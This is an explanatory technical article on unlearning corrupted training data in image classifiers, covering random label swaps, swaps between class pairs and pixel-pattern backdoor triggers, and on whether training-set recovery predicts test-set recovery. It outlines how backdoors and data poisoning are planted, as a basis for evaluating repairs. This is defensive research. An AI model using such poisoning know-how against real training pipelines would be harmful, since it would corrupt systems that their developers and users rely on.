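# Evaluating the Unlearning of Corrupted Training Data: When Recovery on the Training Set Predicts Behaviour on the Test Set

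## What is being repaired and what can be measured

Machine unlearning is a family of methods for removing the effect of chosen training examples from a trained machine learning model. Much of the work on corrupted data is about image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Developers train a classifier on a large set of labelled pictures, adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside the network) until its outputs match the labels. Sometimes they later find that part of the set was bad, for example because annotators confused two kinds of tree or an attacker planted doctored images on web pages that the developers scraped. Retraining a large model on a cleaned set takes a lot of computation and requires knowing which examples to leave out. Unlearning is meant to repair the existing model instead.

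Training can teach a network to reproduce wrong labels rather than average them out. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained two image networks on CIFAR-10N, a version of the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs in ten classes, labelled by human annotators. In its noisiest variant, 40.2% of the labels are wrong. After 40 passes through the data, the networks reproduced 99–100% of those wrong labels. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, notes that standard training reaches over 90% accuracy on the training pictures of ImageNet, a much larger collection, even when every label is random.

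An easy way to check whether a repair method worked is to run the model on the corrupted training pictures again and count the right answers. But the model's users mostly care about pictures it has never seen, and a good result on the training pictures does not guarantee a good result on those.

### Forgetting for privacy and repairing for accuracy

Most early work on unlearning came out of privacy law. The EU's data protection regulation gives people a right to have their data erased. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers turned that right into a technical target, a model trained from scratch on the training set without the records in question. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) calls this retrained model the field's de facto gold standard. On this view, an unlearning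 method succeeds if nobody can distinguish the model it produces from the retrained one.

The formal version needs a little notation. Write A for the training algorithm, D for the training set, S for the records to delete and U for the unlearning method. Training involves chance (random starting values, a random order of examples), so A(D) stands for a distribution over models. The method satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set R of possible models,

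Pr( A(D∖S) ∈ R ) ≤ e^ε · Pr( U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R ) + δ,

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities exchanged. When ε and δ are close to zero, no test on the finished model can reliably reveal which procedure produced it. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) works from essentially the same condition.

Unlearning for privacy aims to match the behaviour of a model retrained without the deleted data, whether or not that model answers correctly. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that a retrained model may still classify a deleted picture correctly because it has trained on plenty of similar ones. The unlearned model should then classify it correctly too, but should get it wrong if the retrained model does. Deleting good data typically makes a model somewhat worse, and privacy work accepts this.

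Unlearning corrupted data aims to improve the model by undoing the harm that bad examples did, so that it gives right answers where it now gives wrong ones. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) named this problem corrective unlearning in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*. If a cat was mislabelled as a truck in the training data, the repaired model should classify it as a cat. No privacy guarantee is needed, so it does not matter if an investigator can still detect traces of the bad examples in the model. Some privacy methods push the model towards equal probabilities for all classes on the deleted examples, as Goel and colleagues note. That would be a poor repair, because the model would stop classifying the cat as a truck but would not learn to classify it as a cat.

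The aims of privacy and repair coincide when developers have found every bad example, because a model retrained without those examples is both the privacy ideal and the best available repair. If developers have missed some, retraining repeats the damage from the missed examples, so *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) does not treat the retrained model as the gold standard for corrective work. Triantafillou and colleagues would give the aims separate names, "untraining" for cancelling the influence of listed examples and "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour, including any part of it that came from unlisted examples.

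### The corrupted set and the part of it that anyone has found

Let D_tr be the full training set. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, mark off these parts of it:

- D_c, the corrupted set, holds every example that is mislabelled or tampered with, whether or not anyone knows about it.
- D_f, the forget set, holds the corrupted examples that developers have found and can hand to the unlearning method, so D_f ⊆ D_c.
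- D_r = D_tr ∖ D_f, the retain set, holds everything else.

The discovery rate, α = |D_f| / |D_c|, is the share of the corrupted set that developers have found. It is usually below 1, so the retain set still contains corrupted data. For example, CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. If 1,000 are corrupted and reviewers catch 300, α is 0.3 and the retain set has 49,700 images, of which 700 are corrupted.

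Goel and colleagues picture developers who inspect a random sample of the training data very carefully, so that the bad examples they find are a random sample of all the bad examples. Li and colleagues built an audit that starts from the finished model instead, and its results give a sense of what values of α are realistic with that approach. For each training example, the audit computes the gradient, the change in the parameters that would make the model fit the example better. It flags the example if the pattern of that change fits some other label better than the given one. On the noisiest human labels for CIFAR-10 and the human labels for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the audit flagged between 31% and 72% of the wrong labels, depending on the network and the dataset. Flagging pictures where the model disagreed with the given label caught at most 1%, because the finished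 model agreed with nearly all the given labels.

A real forget set D_f would also fall partly outside D_c, because between 2% and 6% of the examples the audit flagged had correct labels. The errors an audit finds may differ from those it misses, because it selects them by its own criterion. Experiments that draw the forget set at random omit both complications.

### Three corruptions and where each does harm

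In most of these experiments the researchers plant the corruption themselves, so they know D_c exactly. Three recipes are standard:

- For a random label swap, they choose training examples at random and give each one a random wrong label.
- For interclass confusion, they choose two classes, say cats and dogs, and exchange the labels of some of the examples between them.
- For a backdoor trigger, they stamp a small pattern on some images, such as a few white pixels in the bottom-right corner, and relabel all of those images as one chosen class.

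Goel and colleagues define the affected domain as the set of inputs, both training examples and unseen ones, on which the corruption makes the model perform worse. With a trigger, it is every image that contains the pattern of white pixels, whatever else the image shows. With interclass confusion, it is every picture of a cat or a dog.

When labels are swapped at random, nobody can say in advance which kinds of unseen image the network will get wrong as a result. The mislabelled examples come from every class and carry labels from every class, so no visible feature marks out the affected images. In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the lack of any shared signal among the mislabelled examples, which the network can therefore fit only one at a time. Random swaps still lowered accuracy in their tests. A ResNet-18 (a common, fairly small image network)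 scored 77.9% on clean test images when 20% of its CIFAR-10 training images had random wrong labels, against 88.9% when it was trained only on the uncorrupted images.

An affected domain can be hard to identify for other reasons too. Goel and colleagues mention attackers who conceal which inputs they target, and attackers who want to lower accuracy everywhere.

### Three accuracies

Let f be the repaired model, and let y be the correct label of an input x, whatever label x carried in training.

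**Healing on the training set** is the share of corrupted training inputs that the model now labels correctly:

H_train = (1 / |D_c|) · Σ 1{ f(x) = y }, summed over the inputs x in D_c,

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Images with a trigger keep it during this check. The sum runs over the whole corrupted set, found and unfound, which is possible only for an experimenter who planted the corruption. A developer in the field can run the check on D_f alone, and only after somebody has supplied the correct labels. For cases where the correct labels are missing, Goel and colleagues suggest counting how often the model's answer on the forget set changes, and weighing that count equally with overall accuracy. It is a weaker check, since with ten classes a changed answer can easily be another wrong one.

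**Healing on the test set** is accuracy on unseen inputs from the affected domain, here written X_a:

H_test = Pr( f(x) = y | x ∈ X_a ).

Goel and colleagues call this the corrected accuracy.

**Utility** is accuracy on clean test data, Pr( f(x) = y ) for x drawn from an ordinary test set. Schoepf and colleagues use this version. Goel and colleagues count only inputs outside the affected domain, and the difference matters more than it may seem to. If a share p of the clean test set lies in the affected domain, then

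utility = p · H_test + (1 − p) · (accuracy outside X_a).

For a backdoor trigger, p is 0 because no clean test image carries the pattern, so utility can look perfect while every triggered image still gets the attacker's label. For cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, which are two of the ten classes, p is 0.2, so a 30-point fall in H_test lowers utility by only 6 points. Random swaps have no boundary between affected and unaffected inputs, so it is sensible to treat all inputs as affected. Then p is 1, and healing on the test set is the same as utility.

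Measuring unlearning on both training data and unseen data predates the term "healing". In *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022) measured errors on the forget set as a sign of memorisation, and errors on unseen examples of the same classes as a sign of what they called property generalisation. They wanted unlearning to remove both effects.

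### Memorisation and regularity

A model can give a wrong answer because it has stored one particular example, or because it has learned a rule that many examples share. Feldman made the first possibility precise. The memorisation of example i, with input x_i and label y_i, is

mem(i) = Pr( f(x_i) = y_i, training on D ) − Pr( f(x_i) = y_i, training on D without example i ).

Here y_i is the label in the dataset, which is wrong for a mislabelled example. Feldman counts a label as memorised if the difference exceeds some fixed value, such as 0.5. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of a picture of a cat labelled "chair". Models predict "chair" for this picture if they were trained on it, but not otherwise.

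The consistency score looks at the same situation from the side of the other examples. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, define it as the expected accuracy on an example of models trained without it, averaged over training sets of different sizes n:

C(x, y) = E_n [ Pr( f(x) = y ) ], where f trains on n random examples that do not include (x, y).

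To estimate the score for CIFAR-10, they trained 2,000 models on subsets of each of several sizes, from 10% to 90% of the training set. A high score means the rest of the data is enough to predict an example's label. They compare this to the English past tense, where a speaker has to memorize "went" on its own, "-ed" is a rule that extends to new verbs, and "sang" and "rang" belong to a small pattern in between.

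When a network fits all its training data, the first term of Feldman's formula is roughly 1, and the second term is a consistency score for one size of training set. Memorisation is therefore typically about one minus consistency, as Feldman and Zhang (2020) observe in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*.

An example with invented counts shows how differently two wrong labels can score. Suppose a random swap has given a picture of a cat the label "truck". If we train 1,000 models without that picture, they still learn from thousands of other cats, nearly all labelled "cat", so perhaps 5 of the 1,000 predict "truck" for it. The wrong label's consistency score is then 0.005. If we train another 1,000 models with the picture included, perhaps 990 predict "truck", so the memorisation score is 0.990 − 0.005 = 0.985.

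Now suppose an image of a frog has white pixels in the corner and the label "airplane", and the training set contains 999 other stamped images with the same label. Models trained without the frog still train on 999 images that pair the white pixels with "airplane", so perhaps 990 of 1,000 models give the frog that label. The wrong label scores 0.99, and memorisation is close to zero. The high score depends on the other stamped images, and it collapses if they are left out too, because nothing then connects the pixels with airplanes.

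Feldman and Zhang measure the influence of one training example on one test example by the same kind of difference, comparing training with it and training without it. By that measure, a single stamped image has almost no influence on any test example, although the thousand stamped images together determine the model's answer for every stamped image. Removing examples one at a time can therefore badly understate the effect of corruption that follows a regular pattern.

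Interclass confusion falls between the two cases, and where it falls depends on what fraction of the class is mislabelled. If half of all cats are labelled "dog", the other training examples support "dog" and "cat" about equally for a left-out cat with that label, so its score should be around 0.5. If one cat in ten is labelled "dog", the score should be much lower.

Schoepf and colleagues use "regularity" for the self-similarity of the corrupted set, and they adapt the consistency score to measure it. Their formula draws the training subsets from D_c instead of from all the data:

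C_c(x, y) = E_n [ Pr( f(x) = y ) ], where f trains on n random examples from D_c, excluding (x, y), and n ranges from 0 to |D_c|.

They rank random swaps as low in regularity, interclass confusion as medium and triggers as high. The formula, taken literally, does not quite produce that ranking. Random swaps do score low, because a model has about one chance in nine of guessing which wrong label a left-out image received. But every cat in D_c is labelled "dog" and every dog is labelled "cat". With no correctly labelled cats or dogs to contradict the swap, a model could learn it almost perfectly, and interclass confusion would score about as high as a trigger. The trigger's score would mean little, because a model that answers "airplane" to everything gets a perfect score on D_c without using the white pixels. Leaving the clean images in the training data, as in the cat and frog example, avoids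 both problems and restores the intended order.

### Why a proxy needs a reason

Healing on the training set is convenient to measure because the corrupted images are already available, including any trigger an attacker added, and nobody has to identify the affected domain first. However, evaluators usually want to know about healing on the test set. Schoepf and colleagues plotted the two measures against each other for all three corruptions before choosing to report training-set healing in their main results.

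The training-set figure is therefore a proxy as Jiang and colleagues define the term, a quantity that correlates well with the target but has no direct mathematical relation to it. Two examples show that there is no such relation here. If we give a corrupted model a look-up table with the correct answers for the corrupted training pictures, H_train rises to 100% and H_test does not change. If we instead give a model trained on clean data a table of wrong answers for those same pictures, H_train falls to zero and H_test stays as high as before. The second example is artificial, but a network that has memorised a few random label swaps is not far from it.

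If recovery on the training set predicts behaviour on the test set, this is probably because the corruption is regular. When wrong answers on training and unseen images both come from one learned link between white pixels and "airplane", a repair that breaks the link should fix both. If the model has stored each wrong answer separately, correcting one gives little evidence about its other answers. Mozafari and colleagues use this reasoning to explain a difference between repair methods. Methods that remove a trigger work about as well on fresh images with the same trigger as on the original poisoned ones, whereas methods that undo memorised labels one by one tend to fail when given only mislabelled images that the model never trained on.

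Earlier work has found a training-set measurement that tracks behaviour on held-out data. Jiang and colleagues found that how quickly a model learns an example during training has a rank correlation of about 0.9 with the example's consistency score, which is measured on models that never trained on that example. They had reason to expect this because examples that agree with one another push the parameters in the same direction. For a repaired model, we need to establish whether H_test rises when H_train does, by how much, and for which corruptions.

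## Random label swaps: the damage stays mostly with the swapped examples

The training-set check should predict behaviour on unseen images least well when the corruption is random label swaps, because a network has to fit each wrong label separately. The swaps still lower test accuracy, and they lower it a lot when there are many. The gap between healing on the training set (H_train) and healing on the test set (H_test) therefore depends partly on how many labels are wrong.

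### Fitting labels that mean nothing

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard image networks on the result. An Inception network with about 1.6 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures, with no change to the training settings. The researchers had expected training to fail or slow down a lot, because nothing in the pictures could predict the random labels. On test pictures the network scored 9.8%, about what guessing gives with ten classes. When trained on the correct labels with the same settings, it scored 100% on the training pictures and 85.8% on the test pictures.

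Zhang and colleagues then corrupted only some of the labels. The networks fitted the whole training set, including the wrong labels, at every noise level, but test error rose steadily towards 90% as the noise increased. The researchers concluded that the networks learn whatever real signal remains and fit the noise by brute force.

These results mattered at the time because they undercut a standard explanation of why trained models work on new data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that, under classical theory, training error and test error should be close when the learning algorithm can only produce simple models. An algorithm that can fit any labelling is not restricted to simple models, yet it does well on new data when the labels are real.

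### How a network fits one wrong label

In a training set with 10% random label swaps, a picture of a cat might be labelled "truck". In the first passes through the data, the network learns mostly from the correct labels, because they are the majority and agree with one another. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) found, in experiments on real and random data, that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise. As a result, a half-trained network often gives the right answer for mislabelled pictures. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) describes an early phase with fairly high accuracy on the mislabelled examples, scored against their true labels, and a later phase in which that accuracy is lost. H_train is therefore high in the early phase, before any unlearning.

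Once the network fits the correctly labelled pictures, their errors are small and produce small gradients, while the cat labelled "truck" still produces a large one. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, measured this in a ResNet-9 (a small image network) trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels randomly swapped. The mislabelled tenth of the data contributed about as much to the gradient as the other nine tenths. The two contributions pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity below −0.75 (−1 is exactly opposite) for most of the time the network was fitting the wrong labels.

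If training on a cat mislabelled "truck" made cats in general look like trucks to the network, it would misclassify thousands of correctly labelled cats, and their gradients would reverse the change. The changes that last affect only the answer for the mislabelled picture, so they rely on details peculiar to it. *Towards Robust Learning with Different Label Noise Distributions* (2019) gives some intuition for this with maps of the image regions behind a network's answer. For a picture of a bridge wrongly labelled "dock", the map left out a characteristic part of the bridge. For a picture with candles wrongly labelled "lobster", it spread from the candles to the whole lamp.

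Maini and colleagues also looked for the parts of the network that hold a memorised label. For each of 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled training pictures, they switched off the most important channels (groups of neurons that respond to one feature anywhere in an image) one at a time until the network's answer changed. This took 5.1 channels on average for a mislabelled picture and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. Changing the answer for a mislabelled picture also did less harm to the network's performance on the rest of the training set. So a memorised wrong label depends on a few channels that matter little for other pictures.

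### Why the label does not carry over to a particular unseen picture

Suppose a fraction q of the training labels in a ten-class dataset are randomly swapped for wrong ones. Then a fraction 1 − q of the cat examples are still labelled "cat", and each of the nine wrong labels appears on a fraction q/9 of them. At q = 10%, 90% of the cats are labelled "cat" and about 1.1% are labelled "truck". "Cat" remains the most common label for cats until q reaches 90%, so whatever the network learns about cats in general favours the right answer.

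The swaps can still make the network misclassify an unseen picture of a cat if it resembles a mislabelled training picture in the details the network used to fit that training picture. The resemblance is accidental, and the wrong label could be any of nine, so we can estimate how many unseen pictures will be misclassified but not which ones.

Schoepf and colleagues make the stronger claim that the damage from low-regularity corruption does not spread beyond the corrupted examples. This is nearly true in some settings. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) cites several theoretical results in which memorising noisy labels has no significant effect on test error. In ordinary image networks, the claim is only approximately true, and it becomes less accurate as the number of swaps grows.

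Training on a swapped example can also leave traces that would not show up in H_train or H_test as damage from a wrong label. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) trained networks on random labels and then trained them further on fresh pictures. The first stage sometimes helped the second and sometimes hurt it, because the networks had learned something about the pictures themselves despite the meaningless labels.

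### The arithmetic of a small number of swaps

Let a be the test accuracy of a model trained on correct labels. As a rough benchmark, suppose the network reproduces the noise in proportion, so that a share q of the unseen pictures it would have classified correctly now come out wrong. Then

loss in test accuracy ≈ a · q.

With 1,000 swaps in the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, q is 2%. If a is 90%, the loss is 1.8 points. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so a measured accuracy of 90% has a sampling error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000), or 0.3 points.

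An evaluator could probably use these numbers to tell a complete repair from no repair, but comparing two partial repairs is much harder. If one method undoes 60% of the damage and another undoes 70%, their test accuracies should differ by about 0.2 points, which is less than the sampling error.

H_train can range from near zero, if the network has memorised every swap, to around 90%. With 1,000 corrupted pictures, its sampling error is at most 1.6 points, so a ten-point difference between two methods is easy to see. This is a good reason to report the training-set figure for random swaps, as Schoepf and colleagues do.

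Variation between runs makes the test-side problem worse. Schoepf and colleagues ran their repair method three times on random swaps, with half of the swapped examples in the forget set, changing only the random seed. Utility was 89.1%, 88.8% and 89.6%. That 0.8-point spread is nearly half the total effect that 1,000 swaps could have under the proportional benchmark.

### Testing with one per cent and ten per cent of the labels

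Goel and colleagues (2022) tested random swaps, which they called I.I.D. (independent and identically distributed) confusion. They gave each of a random selection of training images a random wrong label, trained a network on the resulting data, and used all the mislabelled images as the forget set. They measured training-side error on the swapped images against the original labels, which is one minus H_train, and test-side error on the entire test set.

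They needed models with different amounts of unlearning to test whether each measurement could distinguish them. They took a 110-layer network, froze the earlier layers, and retrained the last k layers from scratch on the retain set. Retraining one layer should remove a little of the damage, and retraining all 110 should remove all of it.

The training-side error reliably distinguished these models even when only 1% of the data was swapped. Goel and colleagues report that detectable effects on the test side required swapping about 20%. In their main discussion, they call random mislabelling clearly insufficient to cause detectable changes on unseen data.

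The test errors in their appendix do not quite fit that description. In both experiments below, the training set had 40,000 images. The figures are mean test errors in per cent, with standard deviations, over three runs.

| Layers retrained | CIFAR-10, 4,000 swaps (10%) | CIFAR-100, 400 swaps (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 ± 0.7 | 32.4 ± 1.4 |
| Last 1 | 12.8 ± 0.9 | 32.4 ± 1.2 |
| Last 10 | 12.0 ± 0.7 | 33.3 ± 1.2 |
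| Last 50 | 10.4 ± 0.4 | 31.8 ± 1.0 |
| All 110 | 8.8 ± 0.3 | 31.7 ± 1.3 |

With 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels swapped, test error falls by 5.5 points after full retraining, and it falls at every step along the way. Goel and colleagues acknowledge in the appendix that better unlearning improves accuracy in this test because the mislabelled samples confuse the model less. The supposed threshold of 20% therefore looks too high for CIFAR-10, since the effect on unseen data is already clear at 10%. With 1% of the CIFAR-100 labels swapped, test error falls by 0.7 points, but the runs vary by more than that. The proportional benchmark also predicts a loss of about 0.7 points here, so the damage may well be real but too small to detect.

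The CIFAR-10 experiments also show how much test error varies between networks that should be equally good. In a separate test, Goel and colleagues removed 4,000 random images with correct labels. The fully retrained networks in both tests learned from 36,000 correctly labelled images, but their average errors were 8.8% and 9.3%. On this evidence, a half-point difference between two repairs would mean very little.

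Measured losses are smaller than the proportional benchmark predicts. For the 4,000 swaps, the measured loss was 5.5 points, against a prediction of about 9. In the experiment by Mozafari and colleagues with 20% random swaps, it was 11 points, against a prediction of nearly 18. Both measured losses are around 60% of the prediction. If that ratio also held at 2% noise, 1,000 swaps in CIFAR-10 would lower test accuracy by about 1.1 points instead of 1.8. Two experiments on different networks are weak evidence for a general ratio, but they suggest that the benchmark overestimates the loss.

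How far H_train and H_test diverge depends on the number of wrong labels as well as their regularity. Low regularity limits the effect of each wrong label on unseen pictures, but the effects of enough wrong labels still add up. At 10% noise, a thorough repair raises both measures. At 1% or 2%, most of the change in H_train comes with no visible change in H_test.

### What complete recovery looks like

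If the corrupted examples are a random sample of the training set, the expected value of H_train after complete forgetting is the test accuracy rather than 100%. Unlearning removes the effect of an example, so a forgotten picture is like one the network has never seen, and the network will classify it correctly about as often as it does any other unseen picture.

Hoang, Rana and colleagues (2023) provide direct support in *Learn to Unlearn for Deep Neural Networks*. They removed correctly labelled CIFAR-10 pictures in four batches of 1,000, chosen at random within each class, and retrained from scratch after each removal. After the first batch, the retrained model's error was 9.61% on the removed pictures and 9.62% on the test set. In the later rounds, the two errors differed by at most about 0.2 percentage points. The removed pictures had correct labels, but that should make no difference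 to a model that never trains on them.

Random selection matters here because a retrained model's accuracy on the removed examples depends on which ones were removed. Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) removed sets of 1,000 pictures from CIFAR-10 for *MUBox*, a benchmark of 23 unlearning methods, and retrained a ResNet-18 each time. Test accuracy stayed close to 93% throughout. The retrained model classified 90.1% of the removed pictures correctly when they were chosen at random, but only 67.3% when they were the ones with the highest loss in the original model, meaning those it fitted least well. Such pictures tend to be atypical, and a model gets many of them right only by memorising them, so it can still misclassify them after a flawless repair.

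Real labelling mistakes probably resemble that harder set more than random swaps. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compared human labelling errors on CIFAR-10 with synthetic errors at the same noise level. Annotators tended to mislabel misleading or ambiguous pictures, and networks memorised those errors more easily than the synthetic ones. The ceiling on healing for human errors is therefore likely to be below test accuracy, and an evaluator who expects 90% healing might reject a repair that had fully removed the errors' effect.

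A healing score therefore reads differently when compared with test accuracy instead of 100%. In the three runs of Schoepf and colleagues with half of the swaps found, H_train was 77.2%, 77.4% and 75.2%. These scores are about 23 to 25 points below 100%, but 12 to 14 points below the models' test accuracy of about 89%.

H_train can also rise above the ceiling, towards 100%, if developers have the correct labels and keep training the model on the corrected pictures. The percentage points above test accuracy then come from memorisation, as they would with a look-up table.

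### Keeping memorised labels in separate neurons

If a memorised label depends on a few channels, developers might be able to choose those channels in advance. Maini and colleagues designed a training method for this called example-tied dropout. Ordinary dropout switches off random neurons during training. Example-tied dropout instead splits each layer into two groups of neurons. The "generalization" neurons are active for every picture. Each picture also gets its own small, fixed subset of the "memorization" neurons, which is active only when the network trains on that picture. After training, the developers switch off all the memorization neurons.

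The split works because the gradients from swapped and correctly labelled examples conflict. If a change to the shared neurons helped the network call one cat a truck, training on the other cat pictures would undo it. Training mostly leaves changes to that picture's own neurons in place, because few other pictures use them. The swapped labels therefore tend to end up in neurons that the developers can discard. The developers don't need a forget set to do this, so the discovery rate does not matter, but they have to choose the method before training starts.

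Maini and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers from street photographs) and MNIST (handwritten digits), with 10% of the labels randomly swapped. The table gives results before and after they switched off the memorization neurons. The third column, calculated from the final test accuracy, shows how often a model that had never seen the swapped labels would predict them by chance if its mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes.

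| Dataset | Swapped pictures that still get the swapped label | Expected by accident | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 1.9% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| SVHN | 99.6% → 1.4% | 1.2% | 89.5% → 89.6% |
| MNIST | 100% → 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.0% → 99.3% |

The remaining 3.1% on CIFAR-10 is close to what chance alone would produce, so the network had forgotten nearly all of the swapped labels. A changed answer can still be wrong, so healing may be below 96.9%. If the network treats the swapped pictures like unseen ones, it should now classify about 83% of them correctly.

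Recovery on the training set was also a poor guide to which dataset would improve on unseen pictures. On SVHN, the share of swapped pictures that the model gave the swapped label fell by 98 points, and test accuracy rose by 0.1 points. On CIFAR-10, the share fell by 96 points and test accuracy rose by 3.4 points.

The method lowered accuracy on the correctly labelled training pictures of CIFAR-10 from 99.9% to 90.8%. Most of the pictures the network no longer classified correctly were ambiguous, unusual or already mislabelled in the original dataset, so it had relied on memorising them. A larger shared group reduces this loss but lets the shared neurons learn more of the wrong labels. When Maini and colleagues raised the shared group from 10% to 60% of the neurons in one series of settings, accuracy on correctly labelled training pictures rose from 86.9% to 95.0%, and the share of swapped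 labels that survived rose from 2.8% to 6.9%.

### Flips between fixed pairs of classes

In the label-flipping experiments in *MUBox*, some methods repaired test accuracy but left the flipped training labels in place. The flips followed a fixed pattern and were not random, although the result looks like the separation that random swaps produce. Li and colleagues divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five fixed pairs and exchanged labels only within a pair, such as airplanes with trucks or cats with frogs. They flipped 5,000 labels in the larger version, 500 from each class, and 2,500 in the smaller version. Every flipped label was in the forget set.

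With 2,500 flips, seven methods restored test accuracy on the affected classes, but four of them still gave many of the flipped training pictures their flipped labels. These four included PGU, which Hoang and colleagues introduced, and ℓ1-sparsity, which continues training on the retain set and pushes many parameters towards zero. Both had largely failed on the flipped training pictures, although the classifier worked well again on new pictures.

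The flips follow a rule, but this result is less surprising given that 2,500 flips label only 5% of the airplanes "truck". What the network learns about airplanes in general should be nearly intact, so much of the damage probably comes from individually memorised pictures, as it does with random swaps. A rule of this kind shows up more strongly in test predictions when the flips cover a larger share of a class.

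The pattern differed between the two versions. With 5,000 flips, PGU no longer maintained test accuracy, while ℓ1-sparsity also removed the flipped labels and gave the best balance. These experiments show that test accuracy can recover even when the training labels do not, but they do not identify methods that reliably behave this way.

With 2,500 flips, five other methods produced the reverse result, removing the flipped labels but also lowering test accuracy. One of them was SSD, which weakens the parameters that matter most to the forget set. A badly damaged classifier stops calling the flipped airplanes "truck" because it no longer classifies many images correctly. It would rank as a success if judged by the number of flipped labels that survive. H_train would be less misleading because it counts only correct answers.

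## Labels swapped between two classes: the two measurements move together, but not one for one

The pair flips in the MUBox benchmark mislabelled only a small share of each class, and much of the damage probably came from the network memorising individual mislabelled pictures. When the share is large, the network also fails to learn the difference between the two classes, so it misclassifies new pictures of them. Recovery on the training set and recovery on the test set then tend to rise together, but not by equal amounts, because the training-set figure also includes memorised answers that have little effect on how the network classifies new pictures.

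### The interclass confusion test

*Evaluating Inexact Unlearning Requires Revisiting Forgetting* (Goel, Prabhu and Kumaraguru, 2022), an early version of the paper on adversarial evaluations discussed above, proposed testing unlearning methods with interclass confusion, which swaps labels between two classes. The swapped labels affect the model in a way that nothing else in the training data does. Removing correctly labelled pictures is a poor test, because a model that has forgotten them usually still classifies them correctly.

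The test runs as follows:

1. Choose two classes, A and B, and pick some training pictures from each.
2. Label the chosen pictures of A as B, and the chosen pictures of B as A.
3. Train the original model on the whole training set, including the swapped pictures.
4. Give the unlearning method all the swapped pictures as its forget set, so that the discovery rate is 1.
5. Count how often the repaired model still mistakes A for B or B for A.

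For CIFAR-10, Goel and colleagues used a training set with 4,000 pictures each of cats and dogs, and swapped half of these 8,000 labels. For CIFAR-100, they swapped 400 of the 800 labels for maple trees and oak trees. They picked these pairs because the classes look alike. When they tried five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, from frog and horse to cat and dog, every model confused more pictures as the classes became more similar, but the ordering of original, partly repaired and retrained models stayed the same.

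Their main measurement is the targeted error. Let S be a set of pictures, with S_A the ones that really show A and S_B the ones that really show B. Let C_AB be the number of pictures of A that the model labels B, and C_BA the number of pictures of B that it labels A. Then

targeted error = (C_AB + C_BA) / (|S_A| + |S_B|).

Goel and colleagues use targeted error on the forget set to measure memorisation, and targeted error on unseen test pictures of the two classes to measure property generalisation.

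If the model labels a cat "frog", healing falls but targeted error does not rise, so targeted error is not one minus healing. Targeted error is therefore less sensitive to the model's general quality, and a damaged model can get a good score on it.

"Memorisation" also has a looser meaning here than in Feldman's definition. The training-side figure includes every swapped picture that still gets its swapped label, even those the model would have got wrong without training on them.

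### Why the confusion reaches new pictures

Label noise in one class can reappear at about the same rate in a network's answers for new pictures of that class. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) relabelled the CIFAR-10 pictures as "animal" or "object", and changed the label of each cat in the training set to "object" with probability 30%. They trained a WideResNet (a wider version of the usual image network) until it fitted every training label.

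The network labelled roughly 30% of the test cats "object", although only 3% of all the labels were wrong. Its results on the other animals were largely unaffected, even though no label identified which animals were cats.

In another experiment, Nakkiran and Bansal mislabelled a fraction p of one class as one particular other class and varied p from 0 to 1. The share of that class's test pictures that the classifier mislabelled in the same way rose roughly in line with p. The best possible classifier for these labels would have predicted the correct class until p reached 0.5 and the wrong one after that.

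They call this behaviour distributional generalization. Ordinary generalization means that a model has about the same error rate on training and test data. Distributional generalization extends this to many other statistics of the model's answers. For every function T in some large family,

average of T(x, f(x)) over training inputs ≈ average of T(x, f(x)) over test inputs.

In the cat experiment, T equals 1 if the picture shows a cat and the model answers "object", and 0 otherwise.

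The approximation cannot hold for every T, because a function that picks out individual training pictures would have very different averages on the two sides. Nakkiran and Bansal therefore limit their main conjecture to "distinguishable features". A feature L sorts pictures into groups, such as the ten CIFAR-10 classes. It is distinguishable, with error ε, if the same kind of network could learn from the same amount of data to sort new pictures into those groups with at least 1 − ε accuracy. For a network that fits all its training labels, they conjecture that the pairs (L(x), f(x)) on new pictures have nearly the same distribution as the pairs (L(x), y) in the training data, differing by at most about ε.

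This explains why the noise stays with cats only if the network can recognise cats. A simpler, fully connected network, which cannot properly tell cats from dogs even when trained on the real labels, did not reproduce the pattern.

Nakkiran and Bansal prove the conjecture, under a mild condition, for a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training picture. For a new cat, that picture usually shows another cat, and 30% of the time that cat is labelled "object". Neural networks may likewise follow the labels of similar training pictures, although nobody has proved this. Preliminary experiments suggest that the misclassified cats change from one training run to the next. If several networks vote, most of these mistakes should disappear, because the correct label is still the more common one.

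The figures from Goel and colleagues fit this account. With half of the cats and dogs mislabelled, their original CIFAR-10 model confused 927 of the 2,000 test pictures of cats and dogs, or 46%. However, this is weak evidence for the conjecture. Evenly split labels contain no information about which animal is the cat, so any learning method would do about as well as chance. The 30% experiment is more informative, because most of its cats were labelled correctly and the network still reproduced the noise.

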